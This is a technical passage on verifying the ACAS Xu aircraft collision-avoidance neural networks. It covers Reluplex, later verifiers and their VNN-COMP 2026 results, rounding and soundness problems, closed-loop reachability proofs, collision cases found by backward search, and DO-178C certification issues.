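It cannot always find them. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and therefore expected some cases to take impractically long. Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. Each condition in the puzzle requires at least one of three statements to be true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single unit can test the condition:

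y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result is 1 if any statement is true and 0 otherwise. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore also solve every puzzle of this kind.

### How Reluplex searches

To prove a property, Reluplex searches for a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property. If it rules out every possibility, the property holds.

The search extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities. Simplex gives each variable a trial value. It then picks a variable outside its allowed range and moves it back, adjusting others so the equations still hold. It repeats this until every variable is in range, or until one is out of range and no other variable can be adjusted to bring it closer, which means there is no solution.

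Simplex cannot handle ReLU directly because ReLU is not linear. Reluplex therefore uses two variables for each unit, one for its value before ReLU and one for its value after, and lets them disagree for a while. Suppose the question is whether the output of the two-unit network can reach 0.5:

1. All variables start at 0. The output has to be at least 0.5, so Reluplex moves it there.
2. The output is the sum of the two "after" values, so Reluplex raises the first of these to 0.5.
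3. The first unit's "before" value is still 0, which does not match. Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well.
4. That "before" value equals x, so x becomes 0.5 and the second unit's "before" value becomes −0.5. Its "after" value is 0, which is right.

Everything now agrees, and x = 0.5 is an answer. Reluplex found it without splitting into cases.

When Reluplex checks whether the output can reach 1.5, these repairs keep undoing each other, because repairing the first unit raises x and repairing the second lowers it again. After repairing the same unit five times, a limit the team chose by experiment, Reluplex considers the unit's active and inactive cases separately. The output is x if the unit is active and −x if it is inactive. Neither can exceed 1, so no input gives 1.5.

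Reluplex also narrows the possible range of each variable as it works, which often determines a unit's state without a split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often determined the states of all the others. Each network has 300 units, but for each property, the deepest nesting of splits averaged 69 or less across the networks tested.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. The team gave five of them eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Two solvers solved none, two solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one.

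### The ten properties

The team wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. In these networks the advisory with the lowest score is the best, the reverse of the convention in the compression papers. Three of the properties are:

- Property 1: if the intruder is far away and much slower than the own aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.
- Property 3: if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory.
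- Property 8: if the aircraft are well separated vertically and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network outputs either "clear of conflict" or another weak left.

Property 3 applies whenever all of these inequalities hold:

- 1,500 ≤ distance ≤ 1,800 feet
- −0.06 ≤ direction of the intruder ≤ 0.06 radians
- relative heading ≥ 3.10 radians
- own speed ≥ 980 feet per second
- intruder's speed ≥ 960 feet per second

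The network must then give "clear of conflict" a higher score than at least one other advisory.

These inequalities cover only encounters in which the aircraft are within about 3 degrees of head-on and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second. Less than a second remains before they meet, so a turn can hardly help. The region is about one part in 40 million of the full range of the five inputs. This shows how little of a network's behaviour a single property can cover, although it isn't the probability of such an encounter.

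| Property | Requirement, in brief | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Hours for solved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, slow intruder: low score for "clear of conflict" | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same encounters: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4 | Slower intruder ahead, moving away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
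| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9 | Near intruder after weak right: strong left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

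Out of 171 combinations of property and network, Reluplex proved the property in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out on five. The solved cases took about ten days of computing in total. Property 7 covers the entire input range of its network, which helps to explain why Reluplex timed out on it.

Almost all the violations concern property 2. The team decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even for a distant intruder. That may well be right, but it means the properties were partly guesses about what the system should do, and the team revised one of them after seeing the result.

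The violation of property 8 was a real error. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already indicated the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

They also tested one network for robustness at five arbitrary inputs, checking whether the advisory stays the same when no input variable changes by more than δ. One of the five was robust at δ = 0.025 but not at 0.05. Another was robust at every value they tried, but the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and about four hours at δ = 0.1. Proofs take longer at a larger δ because more units could be either active or inactive.

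### Later verifiers

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex from many of the same researchers, checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Most later tools first calculate an outer limit on the network's possible outputs, and split the problem into cases only if that limit is too loose to prove the property.

Abstract interpretation is the general name for calculating such limits. The tool works through the network one layer at a time, computing a simple shape that is certain to contain every possible value at that layer. If the final shape satisfies the property, so does the network. Otherwise, the result is undecided, because the shape may include values that the network never outputs.

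The choice of shape matters a great deal. Separate ranges for each unit gave a limit of 2 in the two-unit example because they lost the connection between the units. Many current tools keep that connection by bounding each unit with a straight line in x. For x between −1 and 1:

ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2

ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves exactly 1, so this method proves the property without splitting. In deeper networks, the lines leave gaps that grow from layer to layer, so splitting is often still necessary.

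Star sets are more precise. A star set describes a region by linear constraints on a shared set of variables, and it passes through the linear part of a layer without loss. If a unit could be either active or inactive, a tool can split the set in two and follow both parts exactly, or replace them with one larger set to save time. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University that uses star sets, can calculate all the inputs that violate a property, while Reluplex gives only one example.

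A branch-and-bound tool quickly calculates limits for the whole problem. If they are too loose, it divides the problem and tries again on each part. It can divide either the ranges of the inputs or the states of units. Dividing the input ranges works well for the ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs. PyRAT, a tool from the French research agency CEA, divides input ranges for small networks and unit states for larger ones.

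Engineers can also run a quick tool first and a slow one only where necessary. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of networks with the ACAS Xu table in which DeepPoly, an abstract interpretation tool, first checked each small region. Reluplex and another exact solver then checked only the regions that DeepPoly could not decide.

### The yearly competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared these tools in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organizers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. In 2025 the competition stopped awarding extra points for speed, so a tool only has to finish within the time limit (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

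The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. Each has a limit of 116 seconds. These are some of the 2026 results from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*:

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Penalties | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
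| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100% |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100% |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100% |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 0 | 98.9% |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 1 | 98.4% |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 0 | 84.4% |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 0 | 63.4% |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 0 | 49.5% |

For property 1, PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds per network, not counting start-up, and a little over a minute for all 45. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours for each of the 41 networks on which it could prove the property. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition overall, found each violation of property 2 in about half a second or less, while Reluplex had averaged 39 minutes. PyRAT's slowest result on the first three properties took 25 seconds. Some of the speedup over Reluplex comes from newer hardware, since all three leading tools ran on machines with graphics processors.

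The newer results also settle what Reluplex left open. Property 1 holds on all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex timed out, and property 7 is false. Of the 47 violations, 39 are of property 2 and six are of properties 3 and 4, on three networks that the Reluplex team had left out. Those three networks apply when there is no previous advisory and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute, so "clear of conflict" is a sensible output. The last two violations are of single-network properties. One is of property 8, and the other must be of property 7 if Reluplex's proofs of the rest are correct.

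The benchmark no longer separates the best tools, since three of them solve every problem well within the time limit, but it can still expose weak or unfinished ones. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, solved half of this once difficult benchmark by searching for counterexamples and calculating linear bounds, without splitting any problem into cases.

Researchers have responded by making harder versions. Relusplitter rewrites networks, including some from ACAS Xu, so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. The 2026 competition also introduced two sets of 50 ACAS Xu problems in a new format that lets a property refer to several networks, or to the same network more than once. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 problems in the set called "isomorphic", while PyRAT solved 40 and Vibecheck 38. In the other set, called "monotonic", all 50 properties were false, and four tools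 found a counterexample to every one.

### Rounding errors

A proof about real numbers may not apply to a program that rounds them. Computers normally store numbers to a fixed precision, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, whereas (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The same network can therefore produce slightly different scores on different hardware, which could change the advisory it selects when two scores are very close.

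Reluplex, the verifier, also makes rounding errors, because exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 of its main steps, it measures the accumulated error, and if this exceeds one millionth, it rebuilds its equations from the originals. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues say this process increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee them.

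Reluplex reported that property 2 fails on 35 of the 36 networks it tested and holds on one, but several tools in the 2026 competition proved that the property holds on two. Rounding, a miscount or a change in the files could explain the difference.

A verifier can account for rounding by rounding every upper limit up and every lower limit down, so that the true value always stays between them. PyRAT's developers say that its results allow for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they do not say this for graphics processors. Engineers can also prove a property with a margin and show separately that the rounding error in the aircraft's software is smaller than that margin. This would work for most inputs, but not where two advisories have almost equal scores, which is also where the networks tend to depart from the table.

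Rounding had also made the competition's rules inconsistent. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has to obey the input limits exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organizers do not use the counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results in extremely close cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

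### Wrong verdicts

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they have bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955 penalties, largely because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and even α,β-CROWN had one.

A wrong counterexample is easy to catch because anyone can run the network on the input and check the output. A false proof is much harder to detect, and the competition can penalize it only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

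SobolBox samples many inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if none of them violates it. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". Its answers on ACAS Xu happened to be right, and it received credit for 115 proofs with no penalty. A high score on this benchmark therefore does not show that a tool's results are proofs.

A tool called ACT reportedly proved all 200 problems in a benchmark of small vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have a better method, or some of its proofs may be false. The results cannot show which, because the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with counterexamples.

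Researchers have therefore built tests with known answers. SoundnessBench's designers hid counterexamples where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. On this test, α,β-CROWN received its only penalty and NeuralSAT received eight. Another test, SAT ReLU, turns 100 random logic puzzles with known answers into networks, using the construction from the Reluplex team's proof of NP-completeness. SuperSimple got 14 of these wrong.

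Such tests can reveal a faulty tool but cannot show that a particular proof is correct. To make that possible, a verifier can record the steps of its proof for a separate program to check. In the two-unit example, the record would list the two cases and the inequality that rules out an output of 1.5 in each. The checker does not have to search for the cases, so it can be much simpler than the verifier and easier to trust. Katz and colleagues suggested this in 2017, and several groups have since developed it. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such records is a long-term goal for the competition.

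For now, the main support for the 139 ACAS Xu proofs is that different tools agree. This agreement is strong evidence for properties that have been public since 2017 and that many teams have tried to violate, but it is weaker if the tools share methods, as Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN do to some extent. Researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it came second overall without a penalty. If AI can produce a competitive verifier this quickly, independent checking of the verifier's results becomes more important, since people may not have examined all of its code.

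### Larger networks

The ACAS Xu networks are so small that success on them says little about larger systems. The competition includes much bigger networks, mostly for recognizing images:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
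| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Difficulty depends on more than a network's size. The vision transformers have only a few times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but they use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The percentages also depend on how the designers chose the problems. For several of these benchmarks, they removed problems that a simple method could solve.

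Properties for image networks usually require that the answer stay the same when the pixels of one picture change very slightly. In the vision transformer benchmark, the largest allowed change is 1/255 of a pixel's range. An ACAS Xu property, by contrast, can cover thousands of feet of distance and every heading. The VGG-16 result therefore shows that current tools can handle a network with 138 million parameters for slight changes to a single picture, but not that they could prove a broad rule about its behaviour.

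Even these narrow properties can take a long time to verify. In a test on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems overall and on 14% of those for one network. The competition included 60 problems from this set, chosen to include many hard ones, and the best tool solved 38.

Verifying a smaller network in place of the original can reduce the work. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, combine the two networks into one that computes the difference between their outputs, then calculate the largest value this difference can take. If the small network satisfies a property by more than that amount, the large one satisfies it too. They used this method to speed up verification of the ACAS Xu networks.

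For ACAS Xu, the proofs are limited more by how much the properties cover than by scaling, because its designers wanted small networks. Christensen and colleagues point out that such methods give strong guarantees for selected properties but have not shown that a network agrees with the table everywhere. A network could satisfy the valid properties among the ten and still give a wrong advisory in an encounter that none of them describes.

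## Proofs about networks and aircraft in motion

A network can give a reasonable advisory every second and still fly the aircraft into a collision. Suppose that a network always advises a turn when an intruder is ahead and approaching, which is a broader version of one of the open-loop properties. The own aircraft is flying at 700 feet per second and the intruder is coming head-on at 600. They are 10,400 feet apart, so they will meet in eight seconds. In this hypothetical encounter, the network gives these advisories:

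| Seconds | Advisory | Heading at the end | Distance left of the original line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Strong left | 6° left | 73 feet |
| 2–4 | Strong right | Straight ahead | 147 feet |
| 4–6 | Strong right | 6° right | 73 feet |
| 6–8 | Strong left | Straight ahead | 0 feet |

Every advisory is a turn, so the property holds throughout. But the turns cancel out, and the aircraft is back on its original line when the intruder arrives. A strong left turn held for all eight seconds would have moved the aircraft more than 1,100 feet to the side.

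A proof of closed-loop safety has to rule out such sequences. It must cover how the aircraft move after each advisory, which advisory the network issues at their new positions, and so on until the danger has passed.

### Stepping forward from every start

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presents such proofs for two simplified systems, VCAS, which advises climbs and descents, and HCAS, which advises turns. Julian and Kochenderfer wrote these open-source substitutes, based loosely on early prototypes, because some versions of ACAS X were not publicly available. For each system, they computed a table by optimization and trained networks to copy it. The VCAS networks chose the table's advisory 94.9% of the time and the HCAS networks 97.9%.

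These networks are much simpler than the ACAS Xu ones, with fewer inputs and five hidden layers of 25 units instead of six layers of 50. The VCAS networks handle only intruders in level flight. HCAS fixes the own aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185.

The method, forward reachability, works out every situation the aircraft could get into:

1. Divide the possible situations into small boxes, called cells.
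2. For each cell, use a network verifier to find every advisory the network might give somewhere inside it.
3. Start with all the cells in which an encounter can begin.
4. For each of these cells and each of its possible advisories, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later. Every cell that overlaps this region is a successor cell.
5. Repeat step 4 from the successor cells until one of them contains an NMAC, or until the set of cells stops changing.

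In one example VCAS cell, the intruder is 300 to 320 feet above the own aircraft, which is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second. If the network might advise a descent, the model accelerates the own aircraft downwards at 12.2 feet per second squared. One second later, the intruder is 304 to 326 feet above. If the next cell covers 320 to 340 feet, the analysis continues from both height bands in full, although the aircraft cannot reach a difference of 338 feet in that second. If the network might also advise a climb somewhere in the cell, the analysis also models a climb from every point in the cell.

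The calculation therefore includes all possible outcomes, along with some impossible ones. If none of these outcomes is an NMAC, the system is safe under the assumed motion. Any NMAC among them may be a product of the approximation.

| | VCAS | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Questions for the verifier | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time for those questions | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |
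| Smallest separation proved | 390 feet vertically | 1,046 feet horizontally |

In both cases the set of reachable cells eventually stopped changing, so the proofs hold for any length of time. They depend on tighter limits on the aircraft's motion than the optimization used, because a proof must hold for every allowed manoeuvre, while the optimizer can give unlikely ones little weight. In the basic proofs, the pilot follows each advisory at a fixed acceleration or turn rate, and the HCAS intruder flies straight.

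Julian and Kochenderfer then relaxed these limits. VCAS remained safe when accelerations could vary by 5 feet per second squared, but only barely, with a vertical separation of 101 feet. At 6 feet per second squared, the analysis reached an NMAC. HCAS failed with even a slight variation in turn rate. After they retrained it on a table with a lower alert cost, it remained safe with variations of 0.2 degrees per second but alerted more often. They could not prove HCAS safe when both aircraft had the same speed. In general, the method cannot prove safety against an intruder that can manoeuvre as well as the own aircraft, because such an intruder could chase it.

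### Late pilots and sensor errors

To model a pilot who may be up to three seconds late, Julian and Kochenderfer let the VCAS aircraft follow any of the last three advisories. This made many NMACs reachable. For instance, if the intruder is just above, the network advises a descent. A pilot still following an earlier climb advisory passes through the intruder's altitude, so the network reverses its advice, and the late pilot may then start to descend. When Julian and Kochenderfer blocked any second reversal, the NMACs were no longer reachable. ACAS Xa's developers had used the same remedy after seeing repeated reversals in simulation.

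To account for sensor errors in HCAS, the researchers enlarged each cell by 5% of the distance to the intruder before checking which advisories were possible. This took about a hundred times as long and did not produce a proof. In many enlarged cells the network might advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory, so the analysis had to allow for endless switching between them, as in the eight-second example. The researchers expected a higher penalty or a block on repeated reversals to help here too.

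### Using safe regions in place of time steps

Another approach is to check a network's individual outputs without following the aircraft's motion. The proof by Jeannin and colleagues already rules out an NMAC if the network gives only advisories within their safe regions. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) took this approach in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they built a tool that can also handle the curved boundaries of the safe regions.

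Larger VCAS networks, with six hidden layers of 45 units, were tested against intruders in level flight. There is a separate network for each previous advisory. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, in about 20 minutes each. The other six tested failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions each. In one case, the network reversed a climb advisory to a descent, which led to a near midair collision (NMAC) six seconds later. The check left out "clear of conflict" outputs. When intruders could also climb or descend, a less thorough search found failures in the two networks that had passed.

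These failures do not contradict the 2019 proof for VCAS, which covered smaller networks and only the situations an aircraft could reach from a normal start. Teuber and colleagues checked every situation in which safety was still possible, including some that an aircraft guided by the network might never reach.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) examines how likely an unsafe outcome is, again with networks based on VCAS. The result depends on the assumption that the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards at an eighth of g, accelerate downwards at the same rate, or not accelerate.

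### Forward analysis of the ACAS Xu networks

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, applied forward reachability to the prototype ACAS Xu networks. They considered aircraft at the same altitude, which involves only five of the 45 networks. The own aircraft flies at 700 feet per second and first detects the intruder 8,000 feet away. The intruder flies in a straight line at 600 feet per second.

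Their analysis covers every moment, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer checked positions once a second. The difference can matter, because two aircraft closing at 1,300 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot width of the NMAC zone in less than 0.8 seconds. The HCAS result still holds, because the aircraft it covers are slow enough that their separation can change by at most 193 feet in half a second, well within the proved margin of 1,046 feet.

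Clavière and colleagues divided the starting situations into 198,764 parts and split the difficult ones further. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting situations. They neither proved nor disproved safety for the other 9.7%. Most of the difficulty came from intruders approaching from ahead and to one side, for which the proofs covered only about 75% of situations. The team suggested that an aircraft could switch to a more robust controller in the unproved situations.

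*Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) compared two tools, NNV and nnenum, on ten encounters at the same altitude, including a head-on approach and several overtaking cases. In each, the own aircraft could start anywhere in an area 10,000 feet by 400 feet. Speeds were fixed and the intruder flew straight. Both tools proved all ten encounters safe. NNV took about 39 hours per encounter on average and nnenum took 172 seconds, partly because nnenum used a simpler approximation of the motion.

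In two of the ten encounters, the tools computed different advisories for the networks at one step, and the predicted paths then separated, probably because of small numerical differences between the tools. The separation did not change the verdict, but it shows how a tiny difference near a boundary between advisories can grow once the aircraft is moving.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues did not intend their ten encounters to cover all situations. They report that Irfan, Julian and colleagues used forward reachability to verify smaller networks for ACAS sXu.

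### Working back from a collision

Bak and Tran attempted a proof for the ACAS Xu networks over the whole operating range, covering all speeds, headings and directions. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the own aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. When the advisory is "clear of conflict", the own aircraft also flies straight.

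Their first step was to round the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. With a finite number of possible inputs, a computer can simply run the network on each one and does not need to analyse its internal layers. They then searched backwards:

1. Divide all possible NMACs into small boxes by position, speed, heading, last advisory, and whether the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout.
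2. For each box, calculate exactly where both aircraft were one second earlier, given the last advisory.
3. Round these earlier situations to the grid and run the networks on them.
4. Keep the situations in which a network really does give that advisory, and discard the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the situations that remain.

Suppose a box assumes that the last advisory was a strong right turn. One second earlier, the own aircraft pointed 3 degrees further left and was one second's flight further back. If the network advises only a weak right turn in that earlier state, the aircraft could not have reached the NMAC that way, so the search drops this possibility.

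If no earlier situations remain, that NMAC cannot happen. If the search gets back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path from a normal start to that NMAC. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounter without rounding. If the replay ended safely, they made the grid finer and tried again.

The first grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 boxes. Working backwards keeps the search manageable because it skips the vast number of situations that don't lead to an NMAC. It also produces real examples of failure, whereas a forward analysis may reach an NMAC only because its approximations are too cautious.

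### Collisions under ideal conditions

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also produced the collision. The table shows the four cases that Bak and Tran published in detail, with speeds in feet per second. The third column gives how close the two aircraft would have come if the own aircraft had flown straight, calculated from their starting positions.

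| Own speed | Intruder's speed | Closest distance if flying straight | What the networks did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 490 feet | Turned right for almost a minute, ending 309 feet away |
| 114 | 1,100 | 4,260 feet | Turned right into the intruder's path, ending 253 feet away |
| 964 | 1,198 | 56,000 feet when vertical separation ran out | Turned right for 70 seconds, ending 498 feet away |
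| 111 | 390 | 75 feet | Changed from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

Bak and Tran find the second case especially worrying. The intruder was coming from behind and would have passed well clear, but the networks turned the own aircraft back towards the intruder's path. Simulations usually measure average risk, which can stay low even when the networks cause such collisions.

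The networks also seem to be at fault in the third case. If the own aircraft had flown straight, the two aircraft would have passed each other at different altitudes and been about nine nautical miles apart when their altitudes matched. Instead, its long right turn kept it close to the intruder until they reached the same altitude. The final distance was only just under the 500-foot limit, but the turn had removed almost all of the nine-mile separation.

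In the fourth case, the intruder was crossing directly behind the other aircraft. The intruder's direction is given to the networks as an angle from −180 to 180 degrees, so this input jumped from one end of the range to the other although the intruder had hardly moved. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause of the late change of advisory.

In the first case, the networks could have avoided an NMAC without a longer detection range. One second of weak right turn followed by straight flight would have left about 575 feet between the aircraft, a narrow miss, but the networks kept advising a turn. A slow aircraft sometimes can't get out of the way of a fast one, and Bak and Tran suggest that this case might need a longer range because the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range.

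If an aircraft flying at 100 feet per second detects a head-on intruder flying at 1,200 feet per second from 60,760 feet away, it has about 47 seconds before they meet. It could move more than 3,000 feet aside by turning strongly until it was flying across the intruder's track, then flying straight. With the 8,000-foot detection range in Clavière and colleagues' study, it would have only six seconds and could move about 100 feet, so turns alone could not prevent a collision. A slow aircraft may therefore sometimes have no escape, but this does not explain the four published cases.

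All four encounters are unusual, however. In the second, an aircraft flying at 68 knots is at the same altitude as one flying at about 650 knots. The networks also copy only the turn logic of an early prototype. The collisions therefore show that these networks are unsafe in part of their intended range, but provide little evidence about the risk from the standardized ACAS Xu.

### Proof compared with random simulation

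Bak and Tran tested whether ordinary simulation would have found the same problem by running 1.5 million random encounters, the same number as in the first study of the single compressed network. They kept the ideal assumptions, spread the starting conditions evenly over the operating range, and repeated the full set of encounters 100 times.

With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions on average, or one in 88,000 encounters. In these collisions, the own aircraft averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998. Random simulation could therefore have revealed that these networks were unsafe, provided it sampled slow own aircraft and fast intruders often enough. This collision rate is not an estimate of real risk, because real traffic is not spread evenly over all speeds and headings.

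When the aircraft started at different altitudes, a batch of 1.5 million contained 0.07 collisions on average, so a single batch would have contained none about 93% of the time.

Simulation also understated the range of speeds at which collisions can occur. In 150 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, no collision involved an own aircraft faster than 452 feet per second or an intruder slower than 928. The backward search found such collisions with an own aircraft at 882 feet per second and with an intruder at 390. An engineer who relied on the simulations might have approved the networks for speeds at which they can still fail.

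In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight. In random simulations over the full range of speeds and headings, collisions were about 50 to 75 times as frequent when the intruder turned at a constant rate as when it flew straight. Some of these collisions may be unavoidable, since a faster intruder that keeps turning towards the own aircraft can always catch it. Sheikhi and Bak proposed a series of closed-loop tests that starts by varying one input at a time and ends with the full range. They thought existing tools could not yet verify the full-range test.

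### What the successful proof covers

Most of the failures involved a slow own aircraft, so Bak and Tran tried again with its speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They proved that the rounded system was safe on a grid twice as fine in position and speed. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a large server. The proof failed at 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and the search produced the third case in the table.

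This proof applies to the networks with their inputs rounded first, so an aircraft's system would have to include the rounding step for the proof to cover it. Its designers would also have to accept slightly less precise advisories. Bak and Tran argue that this approach could suit certification because the rounding step and network together behave like a large lookup table, and because the method works for a network of any size or type.

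The proof also checks for NMACs only once a second. At these speeds, two aircraft flying towards each other can pass through the NMAC zone in less than half a second, so the proof could miss an NMAC between two checks. Bak and Tran say established methods for continuous time could close this gap, but they did not use them here.

With the fixed speeds from HCAS, the backward search proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe, with rounding, in 61 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors. That is about two processor-hours, compared with 227 for HCAS. The comparison is not quite equal, since the HCAS proof covers the original networks without rounding.

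### Does the original table have the same faults?

Bak and Tran's title calls the "compression" unsafe, but they tested only the networks, so their experiments do not show whether compression introduced the faults or the faults were already in the table.

The fourth case gives some reason to suspect compression. An intruder at −180 degrees is in the same place as one at 180 degrees, so a correct table would hold the same scores for both, but nothing in a network's structure forces it to treat the two inputs alike. The long turns in the other cases could come from either the table or its compression. The table had about as many NMACs as the final networks in earlier simulations, but those encounters included sensor errors and manoeuvring intruders.

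Testing the table should be easier than testing the networks, because the table already rounds by using the scores at the nearest grid point, and the backward search only needs to look up an advisory for each situation. Anyone with access to the prototype table could also replay the four published encounters in seconds. If the table avoided these collisions, the training of the networks would be at fault; otherwise, the designers would have to look at the costs, the model of aircraft motion or the grid.

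The same question applies to HCAS and VCAS, which researchers still used as test cases in 2026. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) uses them to study how well data represent the range of possible inputs. Christensen and colleagues combine networks for the two systems with a small table of corrections, so that the result matches the original table at every grid point. A perfect copy also reproduces any unsafe sequence of advisories in the original, so the original table would need its own closed-loop proof.

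## From verification results to a certification argument

Before equipment can be put on an aircraft, its manufacturer has to give the regulator a convincing argument that the system meets the safety requirements, and proofs and simulations alone are not enough. *DEEL AI Certification workgroup* (Pagetti, 2022) describes certification as the evaluation of that argument. Manufacturers normally make the argument by following established standards. The main one for airborne software is DO-178C, which RTCA publishes and EUROCAE issues as ED-12C.

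### What DO-178C requires

Under DO-178C, engineers write requirements for the software, refine them into a design and then into code, and record which requirement each part of the code implements. They derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. If the tests never run some of the code, a test or requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose. The amount of evidence required depends on the harm a failure could do. The levels range from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor), to E, where a failure would not affect safety.

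For example, TCAS II does not give RAs below a certain height above the ground. A requirement states that height, a few lines of code compare the aircraft's height with it, and testers try heights just above and below it. If a programmer had left a second, forgotten height limit in the code, the tracing or the coverage measurement should reveal it.

The ACAS X table also fits this scheme, although nobody can trace its individual numbers to separate requirements. The industry specification supplies the table, so the requirement is to use it. A manufacturer can compare its copy with the original number by number.

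### Why trained weights fit badly

Training adjusts all the parameters of an ACAS Xu neural network together, and no single parameter represents a rule such as "turn right if the intruder is close on the left". The avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace (2023) therefore considers the tracing objectives irrelevant to neural networks.

Collins Aerospace also points out that coverage measurements are not informative for neural networks. The program that runs a network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and almost any test input will execute all of it. Coverage would reach 100% whether the network was trained well, trained badly, or given random weights, so it can't reveal unintended behaviour or a missing requirement.

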